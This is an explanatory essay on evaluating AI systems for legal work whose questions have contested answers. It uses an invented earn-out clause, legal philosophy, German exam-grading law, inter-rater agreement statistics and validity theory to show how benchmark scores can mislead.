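# Evaluating AI on One-of-a-Kind Cases with Contested Answers

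## Why contracts, lawsuits and deals are hard to score

People who build or buy AI systems compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Benchmarks work best when each task has a ground truth, an answer that a grader can use to mark the output right or wrong. Arithmetic problems have one, and so do many programming tasks, since code either passes its tests or fails them. Much professional work has no ground truth. A lawyer negotiates a given contract once, for one client, and an equally good lawyer would have drafted it differently. The same is true of lawsuits and the structuring of corporate deals. Many questions in such work have contested answers, meaning that competent experts who know the same facts defend different answers. Stone, Salinas and colleagues observe in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* that most evaluations of language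 models as tutors have stayed with fields that have a single ground truth, while many disciplines depend on judgment. Law is one of those disciplines, and researchers have tried several ways of testing AI on it.

### One clause, three drafts

In an invented sale, the founder of a company that makes greenhouse sensors thinks it is worth $50 million, but a large equipment group offers $40 million. They close the gap with an earn-out, which makes part of the price depend on the business's later performance. The group pays $40 million now and another $10 million if the sensor business earns at least $6 million in the second year after the sale. Earn-outs are common, appearing in 24 percent of 2025 sales of private companies outside the life sciences, according to SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026).

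Once the deal closes, the seller carries the risk of a bad year and the buyer runs the business. *M&A Earnouts, Risk Allocation, and Post-Closing Incentive Conflicts* (Chhabra, 2026) lists ways this goes wrong. A buyer can lower the profit figure without breaking an accounting rule by pulling spending forward into the earn-out period or charging the acquired business a share of head-office costs. So the contract needs a clause on what the buyer may and may not do. An AI system has drafted three versions of this clause, and two experienced lawyers grade them.

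| Draft | What the buyer owes the seller | Buyer's counsel | Seller's counsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing. The buyer runs the business at its sole discretion, with no duty to maximize the earn-out. | Best | Worst |
| B | The buyer may not act with the intent of reducing the earn-out. | Middle | Middle |
| C | The buyer must fund and staff the business well enough to reach the target, and work as hard on it as on its own priority products. | Worst | Best |

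Real contracts contain terms much like these. Business Law Today describes a case in which a court enforced a "sole discretion" clause like draft A by dismissing the seller's claim. Draft B follows the merger agreement in *Lazard Technology Partners, LLC v. QinetiQ North America Operations LLC*. Strine (2015), chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, held the seller to that agreement's wording. The seller had asked for duties close to those in draft C, but the buyer refused all of them and the seller signed anyway.

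Suppose that in the second year the buyer merges the sensor company's sales staff into its own sales force to save money across the whole group, without considering the earn-out. The sensor business makes a profit of $5.4 million that year, when it would have made $6.3 million without the change. Under draft A the seller gets nothing and has no claim worth bringing. Under draft B she would have to prove that the buyer acted at least partly to avoid the payment, and on these facts she can't. Under draft C she has a serious claim to the $10 million, because the buyer took away staff that the business needed to hit its target.

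Buyer's counsel therefore ranks the drafts A, B, C, and seller's counsel ranks them C, B, A. Both have correctly worked out how each draft would affect their client. Averaging their rankings gives every draft a rank of 2, a three-way tie that reflects neither lawyer's view. The two sides might eventually sign draft B, as the parties in the QinetiQ case did. But what both sides can accept is a different standard, and a lawyer who opened with draft B would have made concessions before the other side asked for any.

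Some drafts are still wrong for both clients, such as one that puts the profit target at $60 million because of a typing error. A draft that ties the payment to "EBITDA" (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) without defining it is usually wrong for both as well. De Rose (2022) points out in *The Ins and Outs of Earn-Outs* that US accounting rules do not define the term, so the parties have to spell out what goes into it. An answer is defensible if a competent professional could support it with sound reasons, even if others prefer another. All three drafts are defensible for the right client, but a draft with the typing error is not defensible for either.

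### What an ordinary benchmark takes for granted

An ordinary benchmark has a task, a gold answer that experts wrote beforehand, and a score. In an example from *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50, and the system must decide whether the Uniform Commercial Code (the American statute on sales of goods) or the common law governs the contract. A bike is a movable good, so the gold answer is the Code. The score is the share of items the system gets right.

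A careful benchmark also has a held-out test set, which is a set of tasks its makers keep from developers so that nobody can train or tune a system on them. Without one, a high score may reflect memorization. According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 solved most problems on a programming-contest site from before its training cutoff but failed on later ones. Keeping a test secret also has a drawback. Guha, Zhang and colleagues note in *There is no free benchmark* that outsiders can check and improve a public test, but that an organization cannot reuse test data it has released.

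This arrangement depends on conditions that people seldom state because they hold for bikes and the Uniform Commercial Code. There must be only one gold answer, it must be the same for every client, and someone must be able to find it at a reasonable cost. It must also exist by the day of the test, without the system having had a chance to read it.

### Four reasons the answer key may be missing

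The remedies differ greatly depending on which of these conditions has failed. In the simplest case, the answer exists but nobody has paid to find it. For example, there is often an answer to whether the change-of-control terms in a target company's contracts would let its customers terminate, but a lawyer has to read every contract to find it. According to Guha and colleagues, expert labels were so expensive before LegalBench that a legal dataset needed either extraordinary spending or a ready-made source of annotations. Free text costs even more to check, because its mistakes can be subtle and several trained annotators may have to resolve disagreements about each output. In these cases a gold answer is still possible with enough money, but a limited budget means a smaller test.

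Money helps less with scoring where the law itself allows several answers. Suppose the task names the client, and the system must draft for the seller of the sensor company. Draft C now beats draft A easily, but the drafter must still choose a standard for the buyer's effort. Quinn Emanuel, a litigation firm, describes the two usual choices. An "inward-facing" standard compares the buyer's effort with its practice on its own products, and an "outward-facing" one compares it with the practice of similar companies. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*, think the inward-facing kind can favor a seller when the buyer leads its industry, because such a buyer probably tries harder than its rivals. They add that it can also give the buyer more room, since a buyer may be able to change how it treats its own products.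 Two good lawyers for the same seller could disagree about which standard to use. Nick Hafen, who heads legal technology education at BYU Law School, said "We are always arguing about what the correct answer is" during a panel at the annual conference of the American Association of Law Libraries, according to Legal Tech Monitor.

Questions about contracts, lawsuits and deals can have more than one defensible answer, so scoring them against a single correct answer can misrepresent a system's skill. Suppose 30 questions in a test of 100 have two equally defensible answers, and the key lists only one of them for each question. A faultless system that picks between the two at random will score about 85. A system that happens to share the key writer's preferences can score 100 without being any more skilled.

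The best answer also depends on which side the drafter represents, as the three drafts showed, and this is true even of technical details. De Rose writes that sellers prefer to tie an earn-out to revenue, which the buyer's expenses and accounting choices affect less, while buyers prefer a measure of income, which they regard as a better sign of whether the business is succeeding. An answer key that lists revenue as the better measure therefore favors sellers. A benchmark maker can largely fix the mistaken assumption that one answer serves everyone by naming the client in the task, but graders must still judge how hard the drafter should push. A seller who badly needs the sale to close may be better off with draft B than with draft C if C would drive the buyer away, and a short task description rarely contains enough about the client to settle that.

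The last reason is time, because litigation over a deal can come long after it is signed. A Delaware judge wrote in *Airborne Health, Inc. v. Squid Soap, LP* that an earn-out often "converts today's disagreement over price into tomorrow's litigation over the ..." In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion at closing and up to $2.35 billion in earn-outs. The regulatory payments depended on "510(k)" clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, a quick route for devices that resemble one already on the market. The agency then closed that route for the robot's first planned use, and Johnson & Johnson stopped working toward the milestones. This raised the question of whether the contract obliged it to try a slower route, known as De Novo review.

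In 2024 the trial court answered yes and awarded the sellers over $1 billion in all. For the first milestone, it relied on the implied covenant of good faith, an unwritten duty that Delaware courts read into every contract. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed about that milestone. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, LeGrow (2026) reasoned that the unwritten duty did not apply because the parties could have foreseen the agency's move and written a term for it. Yet the court held that the company still should have sought De Novo review, because it had promised reasonable efforts toward the later milestones, which depended on that review. Weinstein and colleagues call this ironic. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that acted for the sellers, gives the final judgment as about $811 million.

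A benchmark maker who put the Auris clause into a test in 2020 would have had no answer key. One who took the key from the trial ruling in 2025 would have had to correct part of it the following January. Now that the judgment is public, any model trained on recent text may have read it, so the case stops being a reliable held-out test at about the time its answer becomes available. Many disputes never produce a public answer. Quinn Emanuel notes that parties often resolve them privately, which leaves little case law on what such efforts clauses require. Even when there is an outcome, it can be hard to use as the key, because the Auris clause reached a judge partly as a result of a policy change at a federal agency. If the quick route had stayed open, the same wording might never have been tested in court, whether or not it was good.

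### Grading without a key

The legal profession has no agreed measure of quality for many tasks. Guha, Zhang and colleagues point out, for example, that no universally accepted metric exists for what makes a contract "good". Benchmark makers have turned to substitutes such as the rubric, a list of criteria written in advance. A grader checks the work against the list and usually marks each criterion met or not met. For the earn-out clause, the list might include "defines profit", "states the earn-out period" and "names who decides a dispute over the figures". Both lawyers would accept those criteria, but they would disagree about "leaves the buyer free to reorganize the business", which one considers a merit and the other a fault. Using a rubric then moves their disagreement from the grading to the writing of the list, where a reader of the final score is less likely to notice it.

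A grader using a rubric can give credit for each criterion met, or count only the tasks on which the work meets every criterion, which gives the all-pass score. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) prefer the all-pass score in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*. They consider a report that catches eight of the ten risks in a deal incomplete, and think calling it 80 percent useful would be misleading because a missed risk might change the price.

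Paired comparison needs no list of criteria. A grader picks the better of two outputs, and a researcher can build a ranking from many such choices. This captures qualities that nobody thought to write down. However, the method doesn't record the grader's reasons, and the choice between draft A and draft C still depends entirely on the grader.

Either method takes expert hours, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades the output of another model or of a person. They usually check the judge by comparing its grades with people's. For *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice tasks, three legal experts graded responses to at least a tenth of the questions in each area of law. The researchers then chose the one of three candidate models whose scores tracked the experts' most closely. Choosing a judge this way is sensible, but it ties the judge to the views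 of those three experts.

Legal benchmarks have moved a long way toward grading finished work in about three years. Of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, which appeared in August 2023, 112 were two-way classifications, such as yes-or-no questions, and 35 were multiple choice. It included only questions with objectively correct answers and left out those on which "reasonable minds may differ". By January 2026, PLawBench was using rubrics to grade legal consultations, case analyses and drafted legal documents. In May, the legal AI company Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a system gets a short instruction and a folder of documents, as a junior lawyer would, and has to produce finished work. It has 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 criteria. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) introduced a private set of 120 tasks that Harvey had built. Guha argues in *LegalBench2*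 that even Harvey's rubrics belong to the older tradition, because they treat a response as correct or incorrect and assume that experts agree on which it is. LegalBench2 instead has several attorneys rank responses by comparing them in pairs, on the premise that the attorneys may reasonably disagree.

### Measuring agreement

Scores given by people or models raise questions of reliability and construct validity. Reliability is how little the score changes when the grader, the run or the occasion changes. Construct validity is how well the test measures the ability it claims to measure. The bar exam is a familiar example of doubtful validity. *Promises and pitfalls* argues that it overweights knowledge of legal subjects, which language models are good at, and underweights the skills used in legal practice. A test can also be reliable without being valid. For example, ten buyer's lawyers would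 almost all rank the three earn-out drafts A, B, C, but that order is reversed if the test is meant to measure how well the system drafts for sellers.

Researchers usually check reliability by measuring inter-rater agreement, the extent to which graders give the same work the same mark. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree. Suppose two lawyers each mark the same 100 contract clauses "accept" or "reject", and each accepts 70. If both accept 60 of the same clauses and both reject 20, their percentage agreement is 80%.

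Some of that is luck. If each lawyer had accepted 70 clauses at random, they would both have accepted 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of them and both rejected 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, and so agreed on 58 percent without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, removes this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52

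A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The same 80 percent agreement can produce very different kappas. If each lawyer had accepted 90 of the 100 clauses and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be slightly below zero. They would agree on 80 acceptances and no rejections, which is a poor result if the purpose was to find the bad clauses. Raw percentages are therefore hard to interpret without the chance rate. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of paired legal responses, reports agreement of around 80 percent in a double-blind check, but a coin toss between two responses would give about 50 percent.

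Kappa in its basic form is for two graders who sort the same items into categories. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of graders, skipped items, and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the graders' actual disagreement to the disagreement expected if their marks were distributed among the items at random. For the two lawyers with 70 acceptances each, alpha is 0.53, almost the same as kappa.

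The usual measure of agreement between graders for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work rather than from differences between graders or noise. It has several versions, which can give quite different results. Suppose one partner gives three memos 60, 70 and 80, and another gives the same memos 50, 60 and 70. The version that measures consistency is 1, because the partners agree perfectly on the order and spacing. The version that measures absolute agreement is 0.67, because it counts the second partner's harshness as error. Consistency is enough for comparing systems graded by the same partners. Deciding whether a memo clears a pass mark of 65 requires absolute agreement, since the middle memo passes with one partner and fails with the other.

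None of these coefficients shows why graders disagree. If buyer's counsel and seller's counsel each chose the better draft from every pair of the three earn-out clauses, they would disagree on all three pairs because their clients have opposing interests. Two careless graders could produce the same figure. One inexpensive way to tell the cases apart is to give each lawyer the same pairs again some weeks later. The two counsel will make the same choices as before, while careless graders will contradict themselves.

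## What theory says about contested answers and valid scores

When two careful lawyers disagree, and each makes the same choices again weeks later, they are not guessing. Either one of them is mistaken or the question has more than one good answer. Anyone who writes an answer key needs to know which, because better graders could eventually correct a lawyer's mistake, but if both answers are good, a key that lists only one is wrong however skilled its author. Legal philosophers have argued about this since the mid-twentieth century. Over the same decades, psychologists have worked on the related problem of how to tell whether a test score means what people take it to mean.

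### Whether hard legal questions have right answers

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, made the best-known case that some legal questions have no right answer. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car. It is less clear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor, because the people who made the rule never thought about toy cars, or about how to weigh children's fun against the peace of the park. Hart says rules have an "open texture", meaning that their words have a core of settled meaning and an edge where the rule doesn't decide the case. At the edge a judge has to choose, and in Hart's view that choice makes a little new law.

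Hart argues that a court's ruling can be final and still get the law wrong. He compares the court to the official scorer of a game, whose rulings are final but who can still misapply the scoring rule. If the only rule were that a goal is whatever the scorer calls a goal, people would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". A benchmark comes close to that game if its only standard is what the graders happen to prefer.

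Suppose the buyer of the greenhouse-sensor company had promised reasonable efforts to reach the profit target. The buyer would clearly break that promise by closing the business out of spite. It is less clear whether merging two sales teams to save money would break it. On Hart's view, a grader can mark the first case against a single answer, but in the second should accept either answer and judge how well the writer defends it.

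Ronald Dworkin thought that even hard cases almost always have a right answer. His favorite example was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case in which a New York court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the judges relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that such principles are part of the law, so judges still have law to apply when the rules don't settle a case. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he described how an ideal judge, Hercules, would decide. Among the accounts of the law that fit past statutes and decisions well enough, Hercules chooses the one that puts those statutes and decisions in the best moral light. The right answer is the one that follows from that account.

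Dworkin accepted that nobody can prove they have found the right answer. In an essay reprinted in *A Matter of Principle* (1985), he argued against the assumption that a legal claim can be true only if someone can demonstrate it. In his example, readers of *David Copperfield* argue about things Dickens never wrote about David, and one reader's view can still fit the novel better than another's. Dworkin allowed that two answers might tie, but he expected ties to be rare in a legal system with many statutes and precedents to fit.

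For a grader, this means that a correct answer key may exist even when experts disagree. Their disagreement doesn't show that the question is defective, and a majority vote is only evidence about the answer, since the one dissenter on a panel of five may be right. A test maker who accepted this view would record the reasons on each side, including the minority's.

Hart's reply appeared in 1994, after his death, as a postscript to his book. He agreed that principles belong to the law but thought that they too can conflict or fail to settle a case, and that judges then still have to choose. J. L. Mackie had argued in 1977 that the results of Dworkin's method would depend heavily on a judge's own moral views, so two judges could both follow it faithfully and reach different results. John Finnis added in 1987 that fit and moral appeal have no common scale, so asking for the best answer overall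 can be like asking for the novel that is both shortest and most romantic. Dworkin later answered in *Objectivity and Truth* (1996) that "there is no right answer" is itself a claim about the law and needs an argument. Someone who merely can't decide should say that they are uncertain. For benchmark makers, this means that a split among experts doesn't by itself justify labeling a question as one with several right answers.

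The Auris earn-out dispute shows how Dworkin's and Hart's views differ. The trial court and the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed about whether an unwritten duty of good faith covered the first milestone. On Dworkin's view, one of the courts misjudged what the parties already owed each other, while on Hart's view the question may have been open until the Supreme Court settled it. Only Dworkin's view implies that an answer key based on the trial ruling was wrong all along.

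Neither theory provides an answer key for drafting. Dworkin's claim is about rights people already have when they come to court, and the seller of the sensor company has no right to draft C before the parties sign anything. One can believe that every lawsuit has a right answer and still think there are many good ways to draft an earn-out. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* takes that position on court filings, where reasonable people can disagree about strategy. Hart and Dworkin agree that some answers are plainly wrong, and a grader can start by identifying those.

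### A German rule for marking without one answer

German courts have turned that starting point into law. Future lawyers must pass state examinations in which they write long opinions on invented cases, and candidates who fail can sue. In 1991 the Federal Constitutional Court laid down how examiners must treat contested questions. *Nachprüfung der ersten juristischen Staatsprüfung* (VG Würzburg, 2020), an administrative court ruling, restates the reasoning. An exam that controls entry to a profession exists to keep out people who lack the minimum competence, so a usable solution must not lead to failure. Where a question leaves room for different views, the examiner has some latitude in marking, and the candidate has latitude in answering (*Antwortspielraum*). The examiner may not mark a defensible solution as wrong if the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons.

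The rule makes a grader judge whether a legal view is defensible separately from how well the candidate argued for it. The Federal Administrative Court explained the difference in a March 2018 decision, which Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Prüfungsrecht* (2018) reproduces with a commentary. Defensibility depends on the state of legal scholarship, and a court can fully review the examiner's judgment of it. The examiner decides how persuasive the arguments are, how well the candidate organized them and how much each flaw should count. A court checks these decisions only for faults such as misreading the script or applying different standards to different candidates.

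The candidate in that case had to advise clients on every legal point that might help them, and the examiners marked him down for leaving several out. He wanted the court to decide for itself whether his analysis was complete. The court ruled against him, holding that examiners decide which issues a task calls for, as long as their reading of the task is reasonable. Wirth (2024), in *Grundzüge des Prüfungsrechts unter besonderer Berücksichtigung juristischer Staatsexamensprüfungen*, explains why courts limit their review. A judge cannot apply the examiner's personal standard and would have to invent a new one for a single script, which would be unfair to everyone else who sat the exam.

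Latitude means that a grader cannot mark a defensible result wrong, but *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) points out that a defensible solution with weak arguments can still earn fewer points than a stronger one. In the earn-out example, a grader working for the seller could not mark the inward-facing efforts standard wrong, but could take points off a draft that adopted it without considering how easily the buyer could change its own practice.

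Under a second rule, examiners may not count the same error twice. In VG Würzburg's *Neubewertung einer Klausur in der Ersten Juristischen Staatsprüfung* (2021), a candidate needed an average of 3.8 points over six papers and had 3.75. One paper concerned an unmarried couple. The man had paid €175,000 toward a house on the woman's land, and after they separated he wanted the money back. The candidate wrongly held that partnership law generally governs such claims. She then considered borrowing a rule from marriage law but rejected the idea because, in her view, partnership law already covered the case. The second examiner criticized that step too. The court agreed that her starting point was wrong, but held that the later step followed logically from it, so examiners could not deduct further marks for it.

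The first examiner had given the paper 3 points and the second 2. If the second mark rose to 3, the paper would count for 3.0 instead of 2.5, and the candidate's average would rise to 3.83, enough to meet the requirement. The court ordered a new second examiner to mark the paper again.

Nagl shows that adding up points under these rules can be awkward. Suppose question A is worth four points and question B six, and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who defensibly answers no never reaches B. Scoring this candidate out of ten limits a defensible solution to four points, while scoring out of four gives full marks for less work. Nagl concludes that the examiner needs a rule for comparing the two paths.

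The German standard is attractive for AI tests because it replaces a question that may have no single answer with one that more often does. Lawyers who can't agree on the best efforts clause may well agree that both versions are defensible. But the standard depends on a published literature for checking whether a view is defensible and on candidates who object to their grades, and benchmarks usually lack both. The Würzburg court expects candidates to cite sources when they claim a view is defensible, but negotiators' reasons for preferring one clause to another often stay in private files. Even human candidates seldom object. Wirth reports that in Saxony-Anhalt in 2022, 2.3 percent of candidates objected to their result in the state part of the first exam and 5.83 percent did in the second exam. An AI system never objects, so a benchmark maker has to provide for appeals, for example by sending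 every rejected answer to a second lawyer who decides only whether it is defensible. As of October 2026, Nagl had found no study that deliberately tested an automatic grader of legal answers with alternative solutions or follow-on errors.

### What an expert's label leaves out

An answer key can mislead even when every expert accepts it, because it records only the experts' conclusions. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf made this argument in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), after watching managers at a large American hospital evaluate five machine-learning tools. Each tool had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried it out. The managers investigated and found that the labels were often uncertain. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish the experts' "know-what", the conclusions that go into the labels, from their "know-how",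 the practices they use to deal with uncertainty in daily work. The developers had trained and tested their tools only on know-what.

Contract work has the same gap. A key might record that the seller's lawyer chose an outward-facing efforts standard, but it would not record that she first asked how badly her client needed the sale, read what the buyer had told its investors about its own products, and checked with an accountant which costs the buyer could shift. A system that picked the same standard because it is common in its training data would get the same mark, and would probably pick it again for a client it didn't suit.

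One hospital and five tools provide only limited support for a general conclusion. A system might also reach good results by a method no expert uses, as a calculator does, and it would be odd to mark it down for that. But a calculator's results can be checked without looking at its method. On contested questions, a grader often has little besides the reasoning to distinguish a defensible answer from a lucky one, which is also why the German rule requires consistent argument.

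### How psychologists came to define validity

Psychologists faced the problem of having no answer key early, because nobody can look up a person's true level of anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to validate tests of such constructs, the unobservable qualities that tests are supposed to measure. When no outside measure defines a construct, they suggested writing down what it should predict and then checking the predictions. If a test measures skill in drafting earn-outs, experienced deal lawyers should outscore new graduates, a month of good training should raise scores, and padding a clause with boilerplate should not. Each confirmed prediction supports both the test and the theory behind it. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong with the test or the theory, but not which.

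Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made part of this more precise in 1959. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same quality, preferably ones that use a different method. It has discriminant validity if its scores don't agree too closely with those from tests of something else. A drafting score that rises and falls with the length of the draft lacks discriminant validity. Nagl cites two results on GPT-4 that raise doubts about convergent validity. Access to the model raised law students' multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but didn't improve their essay results. On the bar exam, the model itself ranked around the 42nd percentile on essays and the 62nd overall. Both formats are supposed to measure legal ability, so a benchmark that used only one of them would have been misleading.

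Samuel Messick later brought the different kinds of validity together under one concept and named two ways a test can fail. It can leave out part of the construct, as a drafting test does if nobody on the other side answers. Its scores can also depend on things outside the construct, such as a preference for revenue targets held by whoever wrote the answer key. Messick also thought that judging validity includes looking at the effects of using the scores.

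Michael Kane turned this broad idea into a procedure, set out most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). In his account, people validate a particular reading or use of a score, not the test itself. They write out each step that leads from the work to the decision and ask what evidence supports it. The decision is only as well supported as the weakest step. There are usually four steps, which Kane calls inferences: from the work to a score (scoring), from that score to the score expected on all similar tasks (generalization), from there to real-life performance (extrapolation), and from that to a decision (decision).

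### A contract-drafting test, link by link

Suppose a law firm gives an AI system 40 earn-out tasks, each with a named client and a one-page summary of the deal. Two of the firm's lawyers mark each draft acceptable or not, and they accept 31, or 77.5 percent. The firm is considering letting the system write the first draft of every earn-out, with a quick review by a junior lawyer.

The first inference is that 77.5 percent reflects the quality of the drafts. It fails if the two lawyers used their own habits as the standard. Suppose a third lawyer reviews the nine rejected drafts under the German standard and finds five defensible. The score becomes 36 out of 40, or 90 percent, although no draft has changed. If the third lawyer is from the same firm, even this check may miss habits that all three share.

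Next, the firm assumes that the system would do about as well on other earn-outs of the same sort. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the firm probably took them from its own files, which may cover many software companies and hardly any medical device makers. The system may also write a different draft each time it gets the same instruction, so a single run shows only one of many possible results. The firm could learn a good deal by repeating the runs and sorting the scores by type of deal.

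The hardest step for the firm to support is extrapolation from test tasks to live work. In the test, the client's wishes came in a summary. A real client may not mention that she has to close before a loan falls due, and a good lawyer would find out. In live work the other side also responds, and a clause that looks strong on paper may lead the buyer to cut the price. When people take an exam, we usually assume that those who have the tested skills can also use them on related tasks. *Promises and pitfalls* argues that this assumption, already doubtful for people, has no foundation for language models, which can reach correct answers through shortcuts and memorized material. Litigation comes too late and too rarely to show whether test performance carries over to live work.

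Even if the system's skill is real, the decision to use it may be a bad one. Suppose one draft in ten has a serious flaw, a full review catches 90 percent of these flaws, and a quick review catches half. Out of 200 drafts, 20 are flawed, of which full review misses two and quick review misses ten. The same test result could therefore justify using the system with full review but not with quick review. Kane argues more generally that evidence for what a score means does not by itself justify a particular use of it.

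### What benchmark makers actually check

Most makers of AI benchmarks have not gone through such a chain. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final set by hand. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the paper's claims.

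| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Authors define the ability they want to measure | 78.2% |
| Scoring uses exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Scoring uses human ratings, at least in part | 13.0% |
| Authors choose at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Authors use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
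| Authors offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the definitions that authors gave, 47.8 percent concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many also relied on whatever data was easiest to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The questions therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle large ones. A legal benchmark built from law school exams could have a similar flaw, since professors tend to write facts that raise clear issues.

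The figures also depend on expert judgment. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.524, using a version of kappa that assumes chance answers are spread evenly across the options. The two lawyers agreed at about the same level on their 100 clauses. A second set of reviewers would probably find the same broad pattern, but differences of a few percentage points mean little. The conferences also took place before the rubric-graded legal benchmarks of 2026 came out.

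The review records whether authors offered evidence of validity, but doesn't measure how valid each benchmark is. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to measure this. Kearns starts from the fact that many benchmarks claim to measure the same ability, so what their scores have in common should be a better guide to that ability than any one score. Psychologists extract this common element with latent factor models, in which each observed score equals a hidden ability multiplied by a weight for that test, plus error.

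Language models complicate this because bigger ones do better on nearly everything. In a primary school, shoe size and reading scores rise together because both rise with age, and a careless analyst could extract a "factor" from them that is really just age. Kearns finds that ordinary factor models do much the same with language models and end up measuring size. A rival method from computer science, known as observational scaling laws, makes no allowance for measurement error and fits the existing benchmarks too closely. His "structured capabilities model" combines the two:

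size → capabilities → benchmark scores (with measurement error)

In Kearns's statistical model, an AI model's size helps to predict its capabilities, and those capabilities produce its scores, with some error. He fitted this model, an ordinary factor model and a scaling-law model to results from a public leaderboard covering a wide range of reasoning tasks. His model fitted better than the factor model on measures that penalize complexity, and it predicted scores on held-out tasks better than the scaling-law model.

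This approach would be hard to apply to contested legal work because it needs scores for many systems on many tasks, and expert grading makes those expensive. A more serious problem is that averaging over tests removes only errors that differ from one test to the next. If lawyers who usually act for sellers wrote the answer keys for ten drafting benchmarks, all ten would reward seller-friendly drafting. The "drafting ability" estimated from them would look strong and consistent, but it would partly reflect a preference for sellers. A statistician could discover this only by adding tests with buyers as clients, not by fitting a better model.

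### Six choices that shape a score

In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha and colleagues sort the decisions behind a benchmark into six kinds: which task to test, which examples to include, how to run the systems, what to measure, which systems to cover and how much to publish. Each can change the result even if the systems stay the same. Their clearest example concerns the choice of which examples to include. Paxton AI, a company that sells legal AI tools, announced in a press release that its tool was more than 94 percent accurate on the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The tool was meant to tell whether a later case treats an earlier one positively or negatively, a task on which an academic study had found "egregious errors" in other vendors' products. But the test data covered only whether one case explicitly overruled another, and a program that counts words and ignores their order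 scores almost perfectly on that data.

Paxton's figure may well be accurate as a score, but it is hard to extrapolate from because explicit overruling is the easy part of the job, and lawyers need help with later cases that narrow an earlier one without saying so. Different choices of questions may also explain why academics and a vendor disagree about how often one legal research tool hallucinates.

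The other choices can do as much damage. Google reported that its Gemini model beat GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after using an unusual prompting method. When others ran both models under the same conditions, GPT-4 scored higher. A model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.77 for patients without a chest drain, who had not yet been treated and so needed the diagnosis most. An average over contracts could similarly hide that a system drafts well for buyers and poorly for sellers. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users choose between two answers, favored companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best, which raises a company's rank even if the versions' scores differ only by chance.

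The first two choices are harder in law than in medicine. As Guha and colleagues point out, whether an X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't depend on whether the patient is in Palo Alto or Tuscaloosa. But the right answer to a question about eviction can vary by county and change from year to year, so a complete test might need a separate version for each county and year.

### Whether validity theory asks too much

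Nobody will build that test, and a developer could fairly reply that the whole theory is equally impractical. Cronbach and Meehl's list of predictions has no natural end, and a company that releases a new model every few months can't wait five years for the lawsuits. Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in almost every benchmark they reviewed, yet many of them have still helped researchers tell better models from worse ones. If legal benchmarks had to meet Kane's standard before anyone could publish them, buyers would have only press releases to judge models by.

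Some psychologists also think that the theory has grown too large. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid if the quality it measures exists and differences in that quality cause the differences in scores. This definition is much shorter, but it is no easier for a contract benchmark to meet. An earn-out clause probably doesn't have a quality that is independent of the client. Its quality for a particular seller in a particular deal more plausibly exists, so even under the short definition the test maker has to name the client.

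Kane's own theory offers a better answer to the developer: bigger claims need more evidence. "Two of the firm's lawyers accepted 31 of these 40 drafts" needs little beyond honest reporting. "The system drafts earn-outs well" needs a fair sample of deals and graders from more than one firm. "The firm can cut its review time in half" needs evidence from live work. A small benchmark is a good basis for the first claim, and the developer goes wrong only by using the third claim as the headline for that result.

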